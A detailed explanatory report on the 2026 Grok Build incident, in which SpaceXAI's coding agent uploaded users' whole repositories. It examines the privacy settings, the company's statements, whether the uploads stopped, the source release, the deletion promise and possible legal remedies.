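After a long session on a small project, the retained prompts might include most of its current files, so the practical difference from a Grok Build upload could be slight for some developers. On a large project, the difference would be considerable, because the prompts would leave out the files and old commits that the agent had not consulted. Anthropic also explained in its published policy why it kept the data, and committed to deleting it automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems had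 flagged something or the law required it to keep a record.

Anthropic's practice gives some support to SpaceXAI's statement, quoted by Slashdot, that Grok Build now "goes beyond other major coding products" in protecting privacy. If SpaceXAI did turn retention off by default for everyone on 12 July, ordinary Grok Build users then had a more protective default than people on Anthropic's consumer plans. This does not justify the collection before 12 July.

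Anthropic's safety reason for retaining data also turned out to allow other arrangements. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that would look for patterns of misuse without retaining business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic dropped its requirement in early September, less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement in which customers can hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

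For debugging, Grok Build could similarly have kept its before-and-after archives on the developer's machine for a few days and sent one only when the developer chose to report a fault.

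## Which settings controlled upload, storage and training

Under that arrangement, developers would decide when a copy of their code left the machine. Grok Build had privacy settings in July 2026, but the best-known ones covered what SpaceXAI could do with code it had already received. A developer could turn such a setting off and still send the company a whole repository.

### Permission to send, to keep and to train

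A developer can give the maker of a coding agent three separate permissions. The first lets the program send data from the developer's machine, the second lets the company store that data after answering the request, and the third lets the company use the data to train a language model.

Refusing permission to upload code also prevents storage and training, because the company never receives the code. If a user refuses only training, the company may still receive the code, store it for months and use it for debugging.

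| Control | Who could set it | What it governed | What tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" on grok.com | The user | Training | Grok Build uploaded a whole repository with the switch off |
| /privacy in Grok Build | The user | Keeping, and by late July also training | It did not limit what Grok Build sent |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | A team's administrator | Keeping | No published test |
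| trace_upload_enabled | SpaceXAI, on its servers | Sending session records, and perhaps repositories | It was on during the uploads and off by 13 July |
| disable_codebase_upload, server version | SpaceXAI | Sending repositories | Uploads had stopped when it was on |
| disable_codebase_upload, local version | The user, in a settings file | Sending repositories | Grok Build queued no repository copies |
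| Telemetry settings | The user, in a settings file or environment variables | Sending session records | Grok Build's log showed these uploads as off |

### The "Improve the model" switch

This switch, in the data settings on grok.com, was for opting out of training. cereblab turned it off before the test that recovered a full repository from a recorded upload. SpaceXAI's server still sent the program a trace_upload_enabled value of "true".

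Nothing suggests that SpaceXAI offered the switch as a way to stop uploads, so TNW went too far in describing this as the failure of a toggle that "was supposed to prevent data transmission". The Hacker News made the fairer criticism that training and uploading had separate controls and that users could see only the one for training. Users could still block uploads through a settings file, though few would have known to look there.

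The test did not show whether the switch prevented training. Cereblab and BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*, a summary of the company's rules for its chat assistant, both say that opting out applied only from the moment a user turned the switch off. A developer who opted out on 10 July would not have withdrawn permission for code sent on 9 July.

It is also unclear whether the switch on grok.com covered Grok Build's repository copies. A user called Dhravya, commenting under cereblab's write-up, had used Claude Code to examine the program and found a separate setting, codingDataRetentionOptOut. Dhravya listed its purpose as training and product improvement. If SpaceXAI used that setting to decide whether it could train on code, the grok.com switch may have applied only to chats. The company did not explain in its July statements how the two settings were related.

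### The /privacy command

In its first statement, on 13 July, SpaceXAI said that it never retained session records or code for teams with ZDR, and that Grok Build also respected ZDR when used through API keys. It said everyone else could run /privacy to disable retention, which would also delete data already sent, according to the full text in CBINEWS.

cereblab then recorded the program's traffic with the /privacy opt-out in use and concluded that it governed retention and did not restrict what Grok Build sent. The test probably came too late to settle what the command would have done to repository uploads. The researcher reported the result on 14 July, when SpaceXAI had already stopped those uploads from its servers.

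However, later evidence supports the researcher's description. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), a log of changes to the published source code, records that on 28 July /privacy opened a setting for coding data and did not change the separate trace_upload setting.

Accounts differ on when users first got the command. cereblab wrote that SpaceXAI added it after the findings came out, while Gergely called it "hidden", which implies that it already existed. Dhravya had found it in the program by 13 July but did not say which version. If the command was new, SpaceXAI was pointing users to a control they could not have used when the uploads happened.

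In comments quoted by CBINEWS, cereblab objected that the uploads had stopped because SpaceXAI changed disable_codebase_upload on its servers, not because of /privacy. That change applied to people whether or not they had opted out. The researcher described /privacy as a per-session retention switch, and argued that the default should be off and that developers should not have to opt out repeatedly to keep their code off someone else's server.

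This is a sound objection to the company's advice. A developer who ran /privacy on 13 July could easily have concluded that the command had stopped the uploads. SpaceXAI partly accepted the point about defaults two days later, when it announced that it had turned off default retention of code for everyone, but it did not commit to never uploading repositories by default.

### Zero data retention for teams and API keys

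An administrator turns ZDR on for a whole team, and it then covers all the team's API keys. SpaceXSI's *Security*, a help page last updated on 10 October 2026, advises most customers against ZDR because several features depend on stored data. A subscriber with no team could not rely on it.

The first statement's wording, "API-key use respects ZDR", was easy to misread. On its October help page, the company says that it stores API requests and responses for 30 days by default, and that ZDR removes this storage only for teams that have enabled it. If the same rule applied in July, the statement meant only that a key followed its team's setting, and a freelancer using a personal key without ZDR would not have been protected. The Hacker News took the statement to mean that ZDR covered API use in general.

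ZDR limits what SpaceXAI keeps, but Grok Build must still send a ZDR team's prompts and opened files to the model. No one has published a recording from a ZDR account, so outsiders don't know whether Grok Build also sent those teams' repositories through the storage channel. The only evidence that SpaceXAI kept none of their code is the company's own statement.

The company had given a similar assurance before the uploads came to light. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/enterprise.md* (2026) preserves the company's guide for business customers as of 28 June, in which it wrote that once a team had enabled ZDR, "zero data retention occurs when using Grok Build". In the guide's more detailed description of a session, the company promised only that it stored no prompts, code or responses for ZDR organisations "at the inference layer", meaning the servers involved in running the model. The bucket was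 a separate system, so a ZDR customer worried about repository copies would have had to rely on the first, more general statement.

### Settings on the server and on the user's machine

Grok Build fetched some of its settings from SpaceXAI's servers. During the uploads, the setting trace_upload_enabled was on. The Hacker News reported that by 13 July the server was returning "false" for that setting and "true" for disable_codebase_upload.

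Developers examining the program disagreed about what trace_upload_enabled controlled. Dhravya thought it covered both session records and repository copies, while wetlink treated them as separate streams with separate controls. The tests on 13 July can't settle this, because SpaceXAI had changed both settings by then.

Users could also change settings on their own machines. The strongest was disable_codebase_upload, which shares its name with the server setting and could be set to "true" in Grok Build's configuration file, config.toml. In comments under cereblab's write-up, wetlink reported trying to override it by forcing uploads on in another way. Grok Build's log still showed a skipped upload and no queued archives.

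The test relied on a log, which is poor evidence that queued files reached SpaceXAI but better evidence that an archive was not uploaded, since a program that never queues an archive is unlikely to upload it. However, the setting covered only repository copies, and session records could contain the text of any file the agent had opened, including passwords.

Session records had their own settings, and wetlink at first got them wrong. An initial comment on 13 July said that Grok Build ignored the relevant lines in the configuration file. But wetlink had run the test with environment variables already set. These are named values that a terminal passes to the programs it starts, and Grok Build gave them priority over the file. After repeating the test without them, wetlink corrected the order of precedence:

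1. Environment variables
2. The local configuration file
3. SpaceXAI's server settings

If the server turned session uploads on and the file turned them off, Grok Build left them off. A forgotten environment variable could turn them back on, but no environment variable could override the local disable_codebase_upload line.

According to Tech Dev Notes' copy of the June guide, a business's administrator could also fix settings in a protected file called requirements.toml, which overrode users' files, environment variables and the server. The company suggested using it to disable telemetry. Nobody has published a test of whether it would have stopped the uploads, but a well-informed business may have been able to control more than an ordinary subscriber would have realised.

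Both lines that wetlink had wrongly dismissed appeared in a configuration guide that came with Grok Build, so SpaceXAI had documented a way to turn session uploads off. Wetlink did not say whether the guide also mentioned disable_codebase_upload, the line that reliably blocked repository copies.

### One request, followed through

The case cereblab tested was almost exactly that of a SuperGrok subscriber who turned "Improve the model" off on 10 July, opened a small project and asked Grok Build to reply only "OK".

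Grok Build sent the prompt to the model. Because the switch did not affect what was sent, Grok Build also sent a Git bundle of the whole project through the storage channel, and the server accepted it.

SpaceXAI probably kept the uploaded code. The company later acknowledged that it had retained data by default for users without ZDR, and turning off "Improve the model" did not give the subscriber ZDR. It is unknown how long this copy would have stayed in the bucket.

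The subscriber had refused permission to train. If the switch covered repository copies, SpaceXAI should have left this one out of its training data, but nobody outside the company could check. If the subscriber had allowed training, the company could have cited its general permission to use customer data to improve models, although users probably would not have understood that to include files they had never opened.

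If the subscriber had instead set disable_codebase_upload in the local file, the prompt would still have gone to the model, but the bundle would probably have stayed on the machine. The company would then have had no copy of the repository to keep or train on.

### Whether SpaceXAI "always respected" privacy settings

In a post reproduced by Gergely, Musk asked users to allow some retention and assured them that "your privacy settings are always respected". This is defensible if it means that each setting did the specific job SpaceXAI had given it. No one has shown that the company trained on code from people who had refused, or that it kept code from ZDR teams. Tests by wetlink suggest that Grok Build obeyed its local settings, but the rest of the claim depends mostly on what happened inside SpaceXAI.

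The claim misleads anyone who takes it to mean that users who asked for privacy got it. Turning off "Improve the model" was a privacy choice, but Grok Build still uploaded the user's whole repository. Many other users had presumably never opened the settings, so they had made no choice for the company to respect, and SpaceXAI kept their data by default.

SpaceXAI chose its words more carefully in its 15 July announcement, which Willison quoted: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." The company did not say which setting it meant. If it meant the local settings, the statement agrees with wetlink's results. CyberInsider understood it to mean people who had turned uploads off through the command-line program. If SpaceXAI meant people who had run /privacy, the statement is hard to reconcile with cereblab's finding that the command controlled retention.

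Gergely mocked the first statement for in effect blaming ordinary users for not finding the command. SpaceXAI did not put it that way, but the complaint is reasonable because the company defended the uploads by pointing to choices that users had little reason to know they needed to make.

### What users had been told

The disclosures cereblab found in July were general. The company's consumer policy allowed it to use data to improve its models unless people opted out. The researcher had looked for a mention of the repository uploads in the install script and the quick-start guide, but had not checked all of the company's documentation.

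The June guide preserved by Tech Dev Notes was written for administrators who needed to know where their company's code went. It described six stages of a session: assembling the prompt and file contents, sending them to the model, running the model, using tools on the local machine, returning the response, and ending the session. It did not mention copying the repository at any stage.

The guide's list of network addresses was also incomplete. The company described cli-chat-proxy.grok.com as the address for model requests and settings, but the recordings showed that Grok Build also sent storage uploads there. The company described Google's storage address only as a backup source for downloading the program. An administrator who blocked Google's address would have left the main upload route open. Blocking cli-chat-proxy.grok.com would have stopped Grok Build from working normally, because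 the program needed that address to reach the model.

These omissions support Gergely's complaint that SpaceXAI had neither asked developers to opt in nor notified them. They do not prove the further charge that the silence was "malicious", because the people who wrote the guide may not have known about the upload code.

The legal terms depended partly on how a developer signed in. The consumer terms that took effect on 10 April, which SpaceXSI has since replaced, covered services for individuals, while separate enterprise terms covered services for developers and businesses, including the API. Grok Build was a developer tool that people could use with a consumer login, so it did not clearly belong to either group. The difference matters for training. BAA Atlas reported that the company trained on consumer conversations by default, whereas SpaceXSI says in its *Enterprise FAQs* that it does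 not train on business customers' prompts or answers.

The *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes a privacy policy clause saying the company may collect information including the features people use, the pages they view and their "Grok conversation history". A repository that nobody opened during a conversation does not fit well into any of these categories, so the clause alone is weak evidence that users knowingly agreed to the uploads.

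SpaceXSI last updated its consumer terms on 27 October. The April version covered "associated applications and websites", and the current one also lists features, tools and software, which more clearly includes a command-line program. People can accept these terms by using the service. That may be enough to form a contract, but it does not mean they know what a particular program uploads.

SpaceXAI now gives more specific notice on its security help page. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records that the company added a Grok Build section to the page on 28 July, about two weeks after Musk's promise. The section covered ZDR, the privacy controls and a new consent screen. On the current page, SpaceXAI says the screen asks for permission to retain data "to improve the product and model", and that users can change their answer later.

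Asking users is a clear improvement on keeping their data by default, but the new setting combines permission for retention with permission for training, which the July dispute had shown to be different. Tech Dev Notes recorded the setting's name as "Coding data, retention, and training", and users either opt in or out. A developer who accepted Musk's argument and wanted to let SpaceXAI keep data for debugging would apparently have to permit training as well.

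xAI's guide for businesses, *Enterprise Deployments*, changed less. The version updated on 10 August listed the same six stages as in June. It still omitted the repository upload, but this was less of a problem by then because SpaceXAI had turned the uploads off.

### The marketing claim that nothing left the machine

The full wording TNW attributed to xAI's marketing was "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session." The missing verb suggests that the quotation is a fragment or a loose paraphrase.

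There is no good evidence that the company published the sentence. No known company page contains it, and the reports by Axios, The Hacker News and CyberInsider do not mention it, although it would have been among the most damaging facts in the story.

The company had also written the opposite in its June guide, which explained that Grok Build sent prompts and file contents to its servers. The same guide said sessions would "stay local-only" if an administrator blocked the address used for syncing and sharing them. Someone could have turned that line into a broader promise, though this is a guess.

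The guide's wording about local sessions could have misled an administrator into believing that blocking the syncing address would keep session records on employees' machines. Grok Build would still have sent the records to SpaceXAI through the address it used for the model.

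## How far outsiders can check that the uploads stopped

Grok Build stopped uploading repositories in July without any change to the program on users' machines. Outsiders have good evidence of this for a few accounts. They know less about later versions, partly because SpaceXAI distributes a ready-made program and publishes the source code separately, and outsiders can't easily confirm that the two match.

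### How a server setting stopped an installed program

Version 0.2.93 fetched settings from SpaceXAI's server, at an address ending in /v1/settings, and those settings determined whether it uploaded repositories. Companies often build programs this way so that they can turn off a faulty feature without waiting for everyone to install an update. SpaceXAI's server began sending a new value, which made Grok Build skip the upload.

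An unchanged program could respond to the new value only if it already contained code to check for it. SpaceXAI's engineers must therefore have built an off switch before cereblab published anything.

### What the retests showed

The Hacker News reported that cereblab ran version 0.2.93 six more times on 13 July, with the new server settings in force, and saw no requests on the storage channel. Even a trivial request to Grok Build had triggered an upload before, so six runs without one are unlikely to be a coincidence.

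Peter Dedene's matching report from another account was important because SpaceXAI could in principle have stopped the uploads only for the researcher who had exposed them. In a comment under cereblab's write-up, wetlink reported that the server had also turned session uploads off on a third machine. But Dedene and wetlink reported only settings, and cereblab was still the only one to have recorded traffic.

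One recording was enough to prove that Grok Build had uploaded a repository, but proving that it has stopped everywhere is much harder because the server can send different settings to different accounts and change them at any time. The Hacker News noted that SpaceXAI had not confirmed whether the change covered every account or was permanent. The company later said it had disabled default retention for all users, but this does not show that the uploads stopped, since a program can upload data that the company then discards.

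The Hacker News reported that SpaceXAI announced its response on X and issued no security advisory or changelog entry. Penligent called the retest "meaningful evidence of a server-side mitigation" but said this was different from a published advisory. An advisory listing the affected versions and accounts would have given other researchers a specific claim to test.

### The upload code that stayed in the program

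Wes Eklund, the Amazon Web Services engineer who had complained to Musk, also examined Grok Build's upload code. Gergely reports that Eklund traced the sudden stop in uploads to the server-side flag and found that the code remained in later updates. The Hacker News describes the same finding for version 0.2.99 and credits a "separate analysis", probably Eklund's, without naming its author.

The Hacker News concluded that the company could turn the uploads back on without an update, and CyberInsider reported that researchers had raised the same possibility. This is almost certainly right for version 0.2.93, because that version uploaded code under one set of server settings and stopped under another. The reported evidence for 0.2.99 is a little weaker because it is code found in the program, not a recorded upload.

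The leftover code does not show that SpaceXAI intended to resume the uploads. Version 0.2.99 came out at most a few days after the disclosure, and turning off a feature on the server is much quicker than safely removing it from a large program.

For users who did not want to depend on the company's server setting, wetlink published a script that checks their local settings. It advised running the script after every update, because Grok Build could update itself and change how it handled those settings. The script reports a failure if it observes no result. It also reports a failure if only the server setting is keeping uploads off, because the company could later reverse it.

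### What reviewers found in the published source

Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust code in the source code that SpaceXAI released on 15 July, excluding comments and blank lines. Only about 3% appeared to be copied from other projects. The size is not suspicious in itself, since Willison counted 950,933 lines in OpenAI's Codex.

SpaceXAI published the code in a single Git commit, so outsiders could not see when engineers added the repository uploads or what the company changed before publication.

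Willison found that the file gcs.rs still contained code for uploading to a Google Cloud bucket. In another file, trace.rs, the function upload_session_state() always returned the error "session_state_upload_unavailable". He concluded that the remnants "seem to have been disabled now". He based this on a first look on the day of the release, with help from Claude Code, and did not do a full security audit.

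Both file names also appear among those cereblab had extracted from version 0.2.93. This suggests that SpaceXAI published a program closely related to the one people had been using, although files with the same names can have different contents.

Gergely quotes the engineer Elliot Arledge, who tried to run the project's automated tests but got more than 190 compile errors. After Arledge fixed the errors, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. Arledge traced the errors to differences between Bazel, the build tool SpaceXAI apparently uses internally, and Cargo, the standard Rust build tool used in the public instructions.

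Gergely took this as a sign that the company had rushed the release, which is plausible given that Musk had promised it only the day before. The errors concerned the tests, so they do not show that the program itself failed to compile.

### Whether SpaceXAI can still restart the uploads

The warnings that SpaceXAI could restart uploads from its servers and Willison's finding that the upload code was disabled are about different programs, so they need not conflict. The warnings concerned versions already on users' machines, while Willison read newly published source code.

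If a function always returns an error, changing a server setting will not make it send anything. SpaceXAI would have to change the code, and users would have to install the new version. But the function Willison described apparently handled session records, and repository uploads appeared in Wetlink's log under a different name, "repo_state". The function's built-in error therefore does not by itself prove that the company had disabled repository uploads in the published code, although Willison's general impression was that it had.

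The official program also kept changing. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), a record of the 4 September release, describes "turn-end trace uploads", meaning uploads after each turn of a conversation. A new setting could make Grok Build wait for these uploads to finish before returning its answer. The setting was off by default, which is easy to misread as the uploads themselves being off.

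The September release was evidently meant to upload something. Tech Dev Notes does not say that these traces included repositories, and a trace is usually a record of what a program did. But the bucket that received whole repositories was called grok-code-session-traces, so the word "traces" does not rule them out. There may also be an innocent explanation, because SpaceXAI had by then added a screen asking users for permission to keep their coding data.

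| Program | What outsiders found | Could a server change alone restart repository uploads? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed version 0.2.93 | It uploaded repositories until the server settings changed | Almost certainly |
| Installed version 0.2.99 | The upload code remained, held off by the flag | Probably |
| Source published on 15 July | One session upload function always returned an error | Apparently not, though the evidence is incomplete |
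| Official release 1.0.20, September | It supported trace uploads after each turn | Unknown |

It is unclear how session uploads went from a fixed error in July to a supported feature in September. SpaceXAI may have restored the function or moved uploading to another part of the program. Or the official program may have differed from the published source all along.

### Why the source may not match the installed program

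Most people install Grok Build by running a command that downloads a binary, a file of machine instructions that people cannot easily read. SpaceXAI publishes the source code separately and says in the repository's README that it periodically copies this code from its monorepo, an internal repository that holds the code for many projects. Users can learn what their installed program does from the public copy only if SpaceXAI built the program from the same code.

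Reproducible builds address this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions, with the same source code and tools, gets an identical file, down to the last byte. An outsider could then check a release in three steps:

1. Download the exact source code for that release and build it with the specified tools.
2. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of the result.
3. Compare it with the hash of the official program.

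If the hashes match, the official program came from that source code or from something that produces the same instructions. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because small differences such as a recorded build time or a folder name can change the hash even when the source code is the same.

Grok Build does not appear to offer a reproducible build. SpaceXAI specifies the Rust compiler version and supplies some of the other tools, which reduces accidental differences. But its instructions include no steps for recreating the official binary or comparing it with one built from the public code. If the company builds its releases with Bazel, as Arledge's findings suggest, someone following the public Cargo instructions would probably get a different file even from identical source code.

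Version numbers are an unreliable way for outsiders to identify the code. The code published on 15 July was labelled 0.1.220-alpha.4, although users already had versions such as 0.2.93. The company changed the label to 0.2.101 a day later, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026). Tech Dev Notes also recorded that the company changed the published code again on 28 July but left the number at 0.2.112, so two different sets of source code had the same version number.

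The update of 16 July also drew attention to a file called SOURCE_REV, which identifies the monorepo commit behind the published code. This is more precise than a version number, but outsiders cannot open the monorepo to check it. The installed program prints a short code after its version number (f00f96316d4b for version 0.2.93). If this code is an abbreviated commit identifier, users could compare it with SOURCE_REV. A match would show which source SpaceXAI claimed to have used, but would not prove the claim.

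Developers can avoid the problem by compiling the program themselves. SpaceXAI supports this on macOS and Linux, but its support on Windows is less certain. They would then know which source code their program came from, but would still have to trust that someone had read the relevant parts carefully. They would also have to repeat this for each update.

### What the source cannot show about the servers

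The published code can show which server settings Grok Build responds to, but not which values SpaceXAI sends to a particular account. It also cannot show what happens to prompts and opened files after they reach the company's servers. SpaceXAI could copy them from the model servers into long-term storage without changing the program on the user's machine. For the same reason, neither the source code nor a test on that machine can confirm that SpaceXAI deleted the earlier uploads.

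On 15 July, SpaceXAI said it was "offering complete user privacy", citing the open source program, the deletion and the new retention default. The source release supports only part of that claim. Developers who run the program with a model on their own computer can keep their prompts from SpaceXAI, but most users send theirs to the company's servers.

Publishing the source still makes hidden uploads riskier for the company. Researchers can compare each new copy with the last, and the company would struggle to explain a network recording that contradicted the published code. SpaceXAI also kept the public copy reasonably current during the summer. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 393430ee4934* (2026) records an update to version 0.2.121 on 6 August, and SpaceXAI's GitHub page lists another on 10 September.

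These updates don't show what a version installed in December does. The most direct check would be to repeat cereblab's canary test on that version, with one account that has allowed data retention and another that has refused it. Whoever runs the test would need to unpack any archives and search them for the marker, because a repository could be uploaded in a format other than a Git bundle.

The recording should also continue until the program has fully closed. When a script runs Grok Build for a single task, the program has, since version 1.0.20, allowed at least about 150 seconds for unfinished uploads, so a researcher who stops recording when the answer appears could miss them.

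## What the deletion promise covers and what it cannot undo

Switching off the uploads did not delete the copies SpaceXAI had already received. Musk promised on 13 July to delete them, and the company described the deletion in different words two days later. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have announced that the deletion was complete. Even after a complete deletion, developers would still need to replace passwords and, in some cases, inform clients.

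### Musk's wording and the company's

In a post quoted by Axios, Musk promised that "all user data that was uploaded to SpaceXAI before now" would be "completely and utterly deleted". He added, "Zero anything whatsoever will remain." He called the deletion a precautionary measure, which avoided admitting that the company had done anything wrong.

The most sensible reading of Musk's promise is that it covers all data that Grok Build had ever stored, which is how The Register interpreted it in a passage relayed by Slashdot. His literal words covered every chat and image that Grok users had ever sent, but he is very unlikely to have meant that, since he was replying to a colleague about the coding agent. The narrower reading would still include session records and personal files from a home directory.

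SpaceXAI used a narrower term on 15 July. In the statement reproduced by Willison, it said it was "deleting all coding data that was previously retained", but it did not define "coding data". Two days earlier it had told ZDR customers that it kept no "trace and code data", a phrase that distinguishes session traces from code. If "coding data" meant only code, the company's promise would not cover session records, including one in which cereblab had found fake passwords. SpaceXAI probably meant both, because it presented the deletion as part of "complete user privacy".

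Both promises covered only data that had already been uploaded. A developer who has since agreed to data retention on the consent screen that SpaceXAI documented in late July cannot expect Musk's promise to apply to the new data.

### Whether the deletion has finished

SpaceXAI's announcement did not make clear whether the company had finished deleting the data. The company began one sentence "With all retained data deleted" and then wrote "we are deleting". The first phrase may have described the result it expected, or it may have emptied the main bucket and still been working through other systems. It is safer to conclude that deletion was still under way on 15 July.

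The Axios headline, "SpaceXAI wipes customer data", made the deletion sound further along than the article did, which reported only that the company would delete the data. TNW noted that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion.

The lack of a later announcement is weak evidence either way. SpaceXAI may have finished deleting the data in July and seen no reason to remind people of the affair. But Musk set no deadline, so at no particular date could anyone say the company had broken its word.

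In the May 2026 version of its privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas, the company promised to delete conversations within 30 days after a user deletes them or closes the account. The terms ConductAtlas recorded in October also allow up to 30 days for deletions users request. On that timetable, SpaceXAI would have finished by 12 August. But those rules cover requests from individual users, and Musk did not say the company would follow them.

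The May policy also let the company keep data for legal, compliance or safety purposes. Musk's promise of "zero anything whatsoever" had no such exceptions, so he was either promising more than the company normally does or leaving out the exceptions.

Business customers with ZDR had a firmer commitment, because they could know when the company was supposed to have deleted their data. According to an excerpt from ConductAtlas, the enterprise terms of May 2026 tied deletion to identifiable events, including delivery of the model's response.

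SpaceXAI also did not publish a list of the systems it would clear, and CyberInsider noted that the company had not said whether it would notify affected users or organisations. It should have been able to notify users individually, because they signed in to use Grok Build. If it had told each user which repositories it held and when it had received them, developers would have known which passwords to replace. Instead, they have to work this out from their own logs and memories.

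### Copies outside the bucket

The repository copies in grok-code-session-traces are the easy case, since both promises plainly include them. Other data is harder to place.

| Data | Musk's promise, 13 July | The company's statement, 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| Repository copies in the bucket | Included | Included |
| Session records | Included | Probably included |
| Photos or documents from a home directory | Included | Unclear |
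| Logs of prompts and opened files | Included | Probably included |
| Backups and engineers' copies | Included, if taken literally | Probably included |
| Usage events sent to an outside analytics firm | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Tests, summaries or indexes made from the code | Unclear | Unclear |
| Models trained on the code, if any | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Backups are a common reason deletion takes longer than a company's announcement suggests. An unofficial copy of an xAI security page describes daily snapshots of critical databases. If the copy is accurate, session information could remain in a snapshot after xAI had deleted the original. The repository copies were files in a bucket, so database snapshots may not have contained them, but xAI could have backed up the bucket separately. Companies often let old backups expire on a schedule. If xAI does this, "zero" would become true only when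 the last backup containing the data expired.

The same page lists a 365-day retention period for data access logs. These logs might show whether an employee had opened a repository. Users should hope that Musk did not mean his promise literally, because erasing the logs along with the code would destroy the best record of what happened to it.

Engineers may have copied uploaded projects to other machines. Musk said that retained data helped with debugging, and an engineer investigating a fault might well download a project. Nobody has published evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI. If it did, emptying the bucket would not delete those copies, and someone would have to find them.

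If SpaceXAI logged model requests separately from the repository copies, it could delete every copy and still have any passwords in .env files the agent had opened.

The usage events that Grok Build sent to the analytics service Mixpanel were arguably never "uploaded to SpaceXAI", and the company did not say whether it would ask Mixpanel to delete anything.

In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a lawsuit over the Grok chatbot filed on 14 May 2026, the plaintiff alleges that tracking code on grok.com gave Google, Meta and TikTok the web addresses of users' conversations, according to Top Class Actions (2026). The case does not concern Grok Build, but if the allegation is true, deleting every conversation from xAI's own servers would not remove what those companies had received.

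Material derived from the code is the least certain to be covered. If an engineer turned a failed session into a permanent test for later versions of Grok Build, the test might contain several of a customer's files, renamed and stored in a folder that nobody thinks of as user data. The duplicate check that cereblab observed may also have left hashes of uploaded files. A hash does not reveal a file's contents, but someone who already has the file can use it to confirm that the company once received a copy.

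### If SpaceXAI trained a model on the code

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting its training data. Once training is over, the model no longer uses the original files, so deleting them does not change the weights. Models sometimes memorise unusual passages and can reproduce them later, which is why developers worry about training on private code.

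A company could remove the influence of certain files by going back to a version of the model from before it was trained on them and repeating the later training without them. That can be very expensive. Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods meant to suppress particular information in a finished model, but it is difficult to confirm that the information is gone.

There is still no evidence that SpaceXAI trained on the repository copies. The most relevant document is SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated on 12 August for the release of Grok 4.6 in the European Union. In it, SpaceXAI says it trained on users' interactions with the model and with its other products. The company describes these as interactions with Grok, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, and does not name Grok Build.

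The dates do not settle whether SpaceXAI trained its model on users' code. The company wrote that it had collected the training data no later than June 2026, when Grok Build had been available for several weeks, but that it continued to refine the model on newer data. People who joined after the free offer of 8 July uploaded their code after the June cutoff, and the company had less than a week to use it before Musk promised to delete it. This makes training on their code less likely, but the same reasoning does not apply to people who had used Grok Build since May.

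SpaceXAI disclosed that it had used "anonymized Cursor workflow data" to develop Grok 4.6, so it evidently considers records of programming work useful for training. The summary doesn't mention Grok Build, but it is so general that the omission is only weak evidence that SpaceXAI didn't use Grok Build data.

### When deletion could destroy evidence

A company cannot always delete data when it wants to, because US courts expect a party to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.

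Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, for copyright cases brought by The New York Times and other plaintiffs. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data under that order ended in September 2025. Under xAI's privacy policy, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, the company would keep information longer than usual if it received a court order.

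No such order is known for Grok Build data, but SpaceX faces plenty of other litigation. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, reported that the company had set aside more than $350 million for probable costs by early August. Two publishers and a group of authors have brought three copyright suits over books allegedly used to train Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

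Most of this litigation probably doesn't affect developers' repositories. The copyright plaintiffs want to know which books SpaceXAI used, and unrelated code would not help them find out. The repository copies could become relevant if the company mixed them into its training data, because the plaintiffs might then ask it to preserve the whole collection.

A lawsuit by Grok Build users would create a more direct conflict, because the uploaded files would be the best evidence of what SpaceXAI had taken from each person. The company could reasonably have expected such a lawsuit by 13 July. Deleting everything immediately would please most users but could make it harder for them to prove a claim. SpaceXAI could reduce this problem by deleting the files' contents and keeping a record of file names, sizes, dates and account numbers. It could also keep a copy under its lawyers' control, but Musk's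 promise would be untrue while that copy existed. SpaceXAI has not said that it did either.

### What users could enforce

A post on X is a weak basis for a contract claim, because users gave nothing in return for the promise. A user might argue that they relied on it, for example by not requesting deletion themselves, but they would still have to show that this harmed them.

Consumer protection law is more promising. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, but they can under some state laws, including California's.

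In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of promising to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts and then keeping the photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The case suggests that a regulator could demand more than Musk offered, since neither he nor the company mentioned deleting models.

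The company's phrase "with all retained data deleted" may carry more legal risk than Musk's post. Musk said the data would be deleted but not when, while the company appeared to say it had already been deleted, which was either true or false on 15 July. SpaceXAI could answer that it had also written "we are deleting", so a careful reader would not have been misled. A legal claim over either statement would be hard to pursue without internal records, which a regulator or court could demand.

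An arbitration clause might prevent subscribers from suing in court by sending their disputes to a private arbitrator. In a separate case about cancelling SuperGrok subscriptions, a California judge refused to enforce xAI's clause because the user had not been given clear enough notice of it, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026). Grok Build subscribers could try the same argument, though its success would depend on what they saw when they signed up.

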